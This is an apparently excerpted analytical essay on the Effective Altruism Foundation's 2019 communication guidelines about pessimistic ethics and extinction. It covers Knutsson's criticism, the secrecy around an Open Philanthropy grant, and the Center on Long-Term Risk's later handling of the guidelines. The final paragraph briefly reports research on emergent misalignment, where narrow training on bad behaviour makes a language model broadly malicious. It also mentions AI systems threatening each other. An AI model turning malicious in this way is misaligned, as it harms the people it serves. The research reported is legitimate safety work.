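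Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life. Knutsson thought both sides could say this about equally well. He thought the same of the reply that utilitarians get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating, and he pointed out that the killing would still be right on this view if it had the best results. In the September 2019 forum discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, he asked readers to imagine the leader of a totalitarian society with the technology to replace everyone except a few allies.

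Knutsson went further and judged replacement the more objectionable of the two. He argued that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder people. But most of the people whom a negative utilitarian would kill want to go on living and threaten nobody, so these comparisons give his argument little support. His more modest conclusion, that world destruction is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to the negative kind, is better supported.

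### Knutsson's doubts about the motive

Knutsson had posted a draft of the paper in September 2017, eighteen months before EAF first drafted its guidelines, so he didn't devise the argument for this dispute, but it shaped his response. In the October essay, he wrote that the official justification would presumably be the fear that pessimistic ethics might lead an extremist to kill, and that he did not believe this was the only reason. He said that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had all done a lot to promote views like traditional consequentialism, which can also justify killing. He suspected that they were worried specifically about killing that would prevent an enormous and valuable future. He also suspected that Beckstead wanted to spread his own ethical views, and that the grant to EAF may have given him an opportunity to do so.

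As an example of what optimism can inspire, Knutsson recalled a young effective altruist who wanted to bring about a "hedonic shockwave", which he understood to mean filling the reachable universe with pleasure. He didn't know whether the person expected Earth to survive it. He also said he feared for his own safety, most of all from someone who cares intensely about a vast, happy future and thinks Knutsson stands in its way. This is the NNT argument with the first belief reversed. Knutsson knew of no attack by such a person, just as EAF knew of none by a pessimist.

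Beckstead acknowledged the danger on his own side by asking extinction-focused writers to mention ideas that discourage extremism. But he never asked them to say less about how good the future could be in case a reader decided to kill for it. EAF made the corresponding request of pessimists, and Knutsson had reason to find the difference suspicious.

Even if he is right about Beckstead, EAF's case doesn't depend on Beckstead's motives. Vollmer and his co-authors themselves worked to reduce suffering, so a violent act in the name of that cause would have hurt them whatever the other camp wanted. Similar implications in optimists' theories don't make pessimistic writing any safer.

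Knutsson's comparison weakens the case for focusing on pessimism. Among the 10,000 invented readers, 40 are naive unilateralists who take ideas seriously. Two of them are pessimists, and some of the other 38 might talk themselves into violence for the sake of a wonderful future. Halving the share of pessimists would change one person's view of the future and leave all 40 willing to act alone, while halving the share of naive unilateralists would leave only 20. EAF could answer that pessimists are more dangerous because they would only have to destroy the world, not build a better one. Knutsson doubted that destruction alone would be easier, since he thought AI was one of the most feasible ways to cause extinction, and the same AI might well fill the universe with new beings.

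## Secrecy, the $1 million grant and the effect on open discussion

EAF's advice would have looked less suspicious if EAF had published it from the start. The most serious claims about how EAF used the advice in private rest on Knutsson's testimony.

### Knutsson as a witness

Knutsson had worked as a researcher at FRI and knew EAF from the inside, but he was already a critic before he saw the guidelines. He began writing his October essay in 2017, and in 2018 he sent an earlier and substantially different version to some of the people he criticises in it, including those who wrote EAF's guidelines.

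He admitted weaknesses in his method. He didn't ask the people he criticised for comment before publishing, partly because he feared for his safety and partly because he didn't expect honest answers from many of them. He thought it fair to object that one should do this kind of thing properly or not at all. In an unrelated part of the essay, he read more into a private message than it clearly supported, and he later apologised. But he doesn't come across as someone who would invent a conversation. He wrote that he didn't ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF, and that Torges seemed to him a nice guy who believed he was doing what was best for those who suffer.

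Knutsson understood from a conversation with Torges that the guidelines were binding on everyone EAF or FRI employed or funded. The September text contains no such rule. Vollmer and colleagues only "encourage" people to follow their advice. Knutsson also wrote that someone told him "essentially" that he could likely get future funding if he followed the guidelines, but he doesn't name this person or quote the conversation.

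The two claims are consistent. If EAF required all its grantees to follow the guidelines, it would naturally mention this condition to anyone who asked about a grant. The remark may have been a description of the rules and not an attempt to buy Knutsson off. It would still put pressure on a writer who needed the money, though Knutsson had a job at Stockholm University and could afford to refuse. EAF's fund made six grants worth $221,306 in 2019 and had about $600,000 left in December.

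### Three contacts with writers

Knutsson gave three examples of EAF's managers contacting people about what they wrote or said.

By Knutsson's account, Torges asked him on 26 July 2019 whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, and offered to help. Knutsson paraphrases this message and quotes only his own reply, in which he said that the paper was already being typeset and that he reacted negatively to the question. Torges dropped the matter. Somebody else had also suggested a change after the journal accepted the paper, and Knutsson hadn't minded that much. Torges's question troubled him because of the agreement with Beckstead and the recent grant. He thought Beckstead would prefer the paper edited or unpublished, and that Torges seemed to be acting on that preference. He infers this last step and offers no message from Beckstead to support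 it. EAF had its own reasons to dislike the title, since its guidelines warn against bringing to mind the option of destroying the world.

Another case involves a philosophy professor who gave a seminar called "Pessimism about the Future". Knutsson quotes the abstract, in which the professor planned to argue that "it is not unreasonable to believe that extinction would be good overall". He recalls mentioning the seminar to Torges, who then contacted the professor. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said. He wrote that it would have been fine to warn the professor against inspiring extremists, but that he worried about attempts to silence such people or get them to edit their work. The episode is weak evidence of pressure, and it may have happened before the grant, since Knutsson dates it only to "a while back".

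In the remaining case, Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken with someone who was about to post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. This was the September 2019 post on replacing humanity with happier beings, which quoted Knutsson's paper. According to Knutsson's paraphrase, Vollmer said he might have discouraged the person from posting if the post had used a "world destruction" framing. It didn't, and the post went up. Vollmer was describing only what he might have done, and he volunteered it to Knutsson. But Knutsson had reason to worry that a co-director of an organisation that had just received $1 million was willing to discourage a public discussion because of its framing.

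None of these contacts is known to have stopped anyone from publishing. Knutsson's paper came out under its own title, the forum post appeared, and nobody has reported what happened to the professor's work. But the contacts are a poor measure of the guidelines' overall effect, because EAF asked writers to reconsider their topic before they began, and there would be no evidence of essays they decided not to write.

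Knutsson also recalled, with less certainty, an older conversation between Gloor and MacAskill about a compromise under which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or perhaps three times as important as happiness (the n in the earlier lottery example). He didn't know whether they had agreed on anything, but he thought nobody should make such agreements behind the scenes. Private conversations about ethics are harmless in themselves, but it is a problem if people present a negotiated number to the public as the conclusion of an argument.

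### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The grant gave EAF $1,000,000 over two years for some of its research and its general operations. Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel were the grant investigators. EAF budgeted $994,000 for 2020, so the grant was worth about half a year's spending in each of its two years, and the funder's opinion clearly mattered. EAF could still have survived for a while without the grant, since it had 15 months of reserves in early November 2019, although these may already have included some of the grant money.

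The funder, Open Philanthropy, clearly wanted EAF to communicate differently. It wrote on its public page about the grant that EAF's speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. For this reason it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work so far, though it liked some projects without reservation. It also wrote that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF, and other grantees in the area, to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". Someone other than the investigators wrote the page, but an investigator and EAF's staff reviewed it, so EAF presumably knew that the public would read this.

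It is harder to show that the grant depended on the guidelines. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF hadn't written them. EAF came close to confirming this in its plans for 2020, where it wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The timing also fits, since EAF had a draft in March and received the grant in July. Beckstead wrote the companion document and investigated the grant, so he knew about both.

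This evidence makes it likely that the guidelines helped EAF get the money. But a grant can depend on something the applicant has already done without the funder ever having demanded it. Whether Open Philanthropy demanded the guidelines might have made little difference to EAF's staff, who could infer a funder's wishes without a formal condition. It matters more for judging Open Philanthropy, because an undisclosed condition would be much harder to reconcile with its public commitment to openness.

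Knutsson tried to find out. On 31 October 2019, as Knutsson (2019) recorded in an e-mail exchange he put online, he asked Open Philanthropy:

- whether it had explicitly or implicitly made the grant conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines;
- whether anyone there had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant likelier or larger;
- whether Beckstead had influenced EAF's text, and if so, whether he did this as part of his job or as a private person;
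- whether staff had tried to influence which ideas other grant recipients discussed in public.

Michael Levine, a communications officer, replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond the grant page. Knutsson then asked more directly whether it had ever made a grant on the undisclosed condition that the recipient not endorse the idea that the future will be bad. Levine gave the same answer on 8 November. Knutsson paraphrased these replies because Levine hadn't said whether Knutsson could share them.

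Torges, too, refused that month to answer questions about the grant. In Knutsson (2019), the record of their exchange, Knutsson also asked whether Beckstead had wanted the guidelines to recommend his own dissertation, and whether anyone outside EAF had commented on the reading list. These refusals prove little, because an organisation may refuse to answer a hostile critic if it expects every reply to lead to more questions. But if there had been no condition, either organisation could have given a short and useful answer by saying "no". Both had advertised their openness, and Knutsson quoted EAF's claim that it "strives for full transparency" and Open Philanthropy's statement that openness was "a core value".

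Knutsson also asked whether one function of the grant was to silence certain pessimistic views. The best evidence that it was is Torges's message that EAF would promote future pessimism less, together with the claim that the guidelines bound staff and grantees. If both are accurate, Open Philanthropy, which had publicly said that it wanted more careful communication, was funding an organisation that restricted what its own people published about the value of the future.

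"Silence" is too strong a word, because the guidelines still let writers defend pessimism in a balanced way. EAF had also begun to reduce its moral advocacy before Open Philanthropy's grant, and the grant probably strengthened that change. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy paid EAF to suppress any particular work.

The secrecy did harm even if everyone's motives were good. Readers of the grant page could learn that Open Philanthropy wanted an emphasis on shared objectives, but not that two sets of guidelines existed. Suppose a student reads an essay on s-risks that cites Beckstead's dissertation and notes that many effective altruists disagree with the author. She will probably assume that the author chose the citation on its merits and added the caveat out of modesty. If EAF funded the author and required both, she would want to know. A reader who finds a paragraph on s-risks at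 80,000 Hours would likewise want to know that the publisher has endorsed guidelines recommending such paragraphs. Publishing the guidelines would have solved this with almost no downside.

### EAF's admissions and the reaction on the forum

EAF described the feedback on its guidelines as largely positive, but in its December post it listed the consultation among its mistakes of 2019. It thought it should have sought feedback more systematically and acknowledged that some people in its network were dissatisfied as a result. This makes the positive feedback less informative, because EAF may have heard mainly from people who were already sympathetic.

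EAF also regretted publishing so late, because it had planned only a general update at the end of the year. It said community members had suggested publishing, but didn't say whether Knutsson's essay, then two months old, had influenced the decision. It still didn't release the July version, which was the closest in time to the grant.

Other effective altruists had meanwhile received the essay coolly. The day after Knutsson published it, someone else linked to it on the forum under the title *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*. One commenter called it "a trumped up and petty drama piece" and objected that Knutsson had barely tried to verify his claims, had given the accused no right of reply and had published confidential correspondence. Another wanted a better-researched essay a third as long.

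These are fair criticisms of the essay, but the commenters said little about the guidelines and mostly discussed unrelated accusations. The commenter who disliked the drama thought that "guidelines to not encourage people to try to end the world seem very reasonable". That is true of EAF's main aim, but the commenter overlooked its advice not to mention how the future could be bad overall. Someone else pointed out that organisations set ethical standards for how they conduct and share research. That would be a good reply to an employee's complaint, but EAF also wanted university academics to follow its standards. Some commenters may have seen only a shorter version of the argument, since Knutsson later told the forum that he had expanded his section on the guidelines.

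The secrecy hurt EAF here as well. A reader of its December post said the arrangement had seemed at the time like a one-sided compromise in return for grants, and that they had not heard of Beckstead's guidelines before. EAF replied that the essay had mentioned those guidelines only in passing and that readers seemed to have got an incomplete or incorrect impression. EAF could have prevented this misunderstanding by publishing both documents in July.

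In an April 2021 forum discussion about longtermism, a commenter who had earlier discussed the guidelines with Vollmer cited them as evidence that influential organisations were biased against suffering-focused views. The commenter argued that the guidelines steered people away from moral views on which the future may be bad and extinction may be good, but didn't know whether they were still in force. Another participant already found the general claim of bias plausible.

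### The promised reassessment

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. CLR, which Vollmer had left in June of that year, became responsible for the reassessment. In its plans for 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said it would evaluate the guidelines' effects but had postponed this by a few months.

In its review of 2021, CLR reported that after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it had decided to extend its "commitment to the communication guidelines" until at least the end of 2022. It admitted that it had put fewer resources into the question than it would have liked, and planned a more thorough effort for 2022. It published no findings on whether the guidelines had reduced the risk of violence, improved cooperation or discouraged good work.

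CLR was therefore treating the guidelines as a commitment and consulting its former grantmaker about whether to keep them. This supports Knutsson's view that Open Philanthropy had a continuing interest in them, but it doesn't show that CLR kept them for the money. The two-year grant from 2019 would have run out around the middle of 2021, and CLR said that its good financial position at the end of that year was mainly due to another organisation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. CLR may have hoped for further grants from Open Philanthropy or thought the cooperation was worth continuing for other reasons.

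The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) doesn't mention the guidelines in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), where a result of the more thorough effort would have belonged. By then it had other problems, including a funding shortfall that led it to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%. Clifton (2023), CLR's new executive director, didn't mention the guidelines in the following year's review either, but reported that Torges had left. CLR also doesn't mention them in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) or on its transparency page, which it updated in October 2026. That page lists Open Philanthropy among CLR's funders.

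CLR did not say in any of these places whether it had renewed or ended the commitment. The commitment may have lapsed after 2022, or staff may still follow the advice out of habit or conviction. Citing the guidelines as CLR's current policy without checking would be a mistake. CLR had promised a reassessment and delayed it twice, so it owed its readers at least a sentence on what it had decided.

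### Why much of CLR's research stays unpublished

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has continued to be cautious about publishing. In its 2022 review, it wrote, "We consider raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful", and gave this as the reason much of its research remained unpublished. It also said that communicating carefully limited its tools for outreach. It described its community's growth as modest and expected that growth to stagnate without broader outreach to effective altruists.

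This resembles the 2019 advice to circulate sensitive texts privately, but the guidelines may not have caused it. CLR didn't explain which harm it had in mind. EAF's guidelines were mainly about pessimists who might try to cause extinction, whereas much of CLR's research is about conflict between AI systems, including threats to cause suffering. A detailed account of which threats work best could be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted to make them, even an optimist about the future.

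Some research also went unpublished for more ordinary reasons. EAF admitted in 2019 that it had fallen short of its goals for written research. In 2022, CLR had not shared a significant majority of one group's research with its intended audience, and much of that research was unfinished. Two other researchers had many ideas they hadn't written up. Clifton reported in 2023 that most of the work on one cause of conflict, in which AI systems race to make binding commitments, was not public. But he called the backlog "research debt" and made turning it into shareable results a priority for 2024.

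By 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was publishing more openly on some subjects. It reported that it had collaborated on the original paper about emergent misalignment, where training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had followed up on this work. That research concerns a practical problem and does not address whether the future will be good, so it is the sort of publication EAF had recommended in 2019. Much of CLR's research on when and how to intervene against s-risks remained private.
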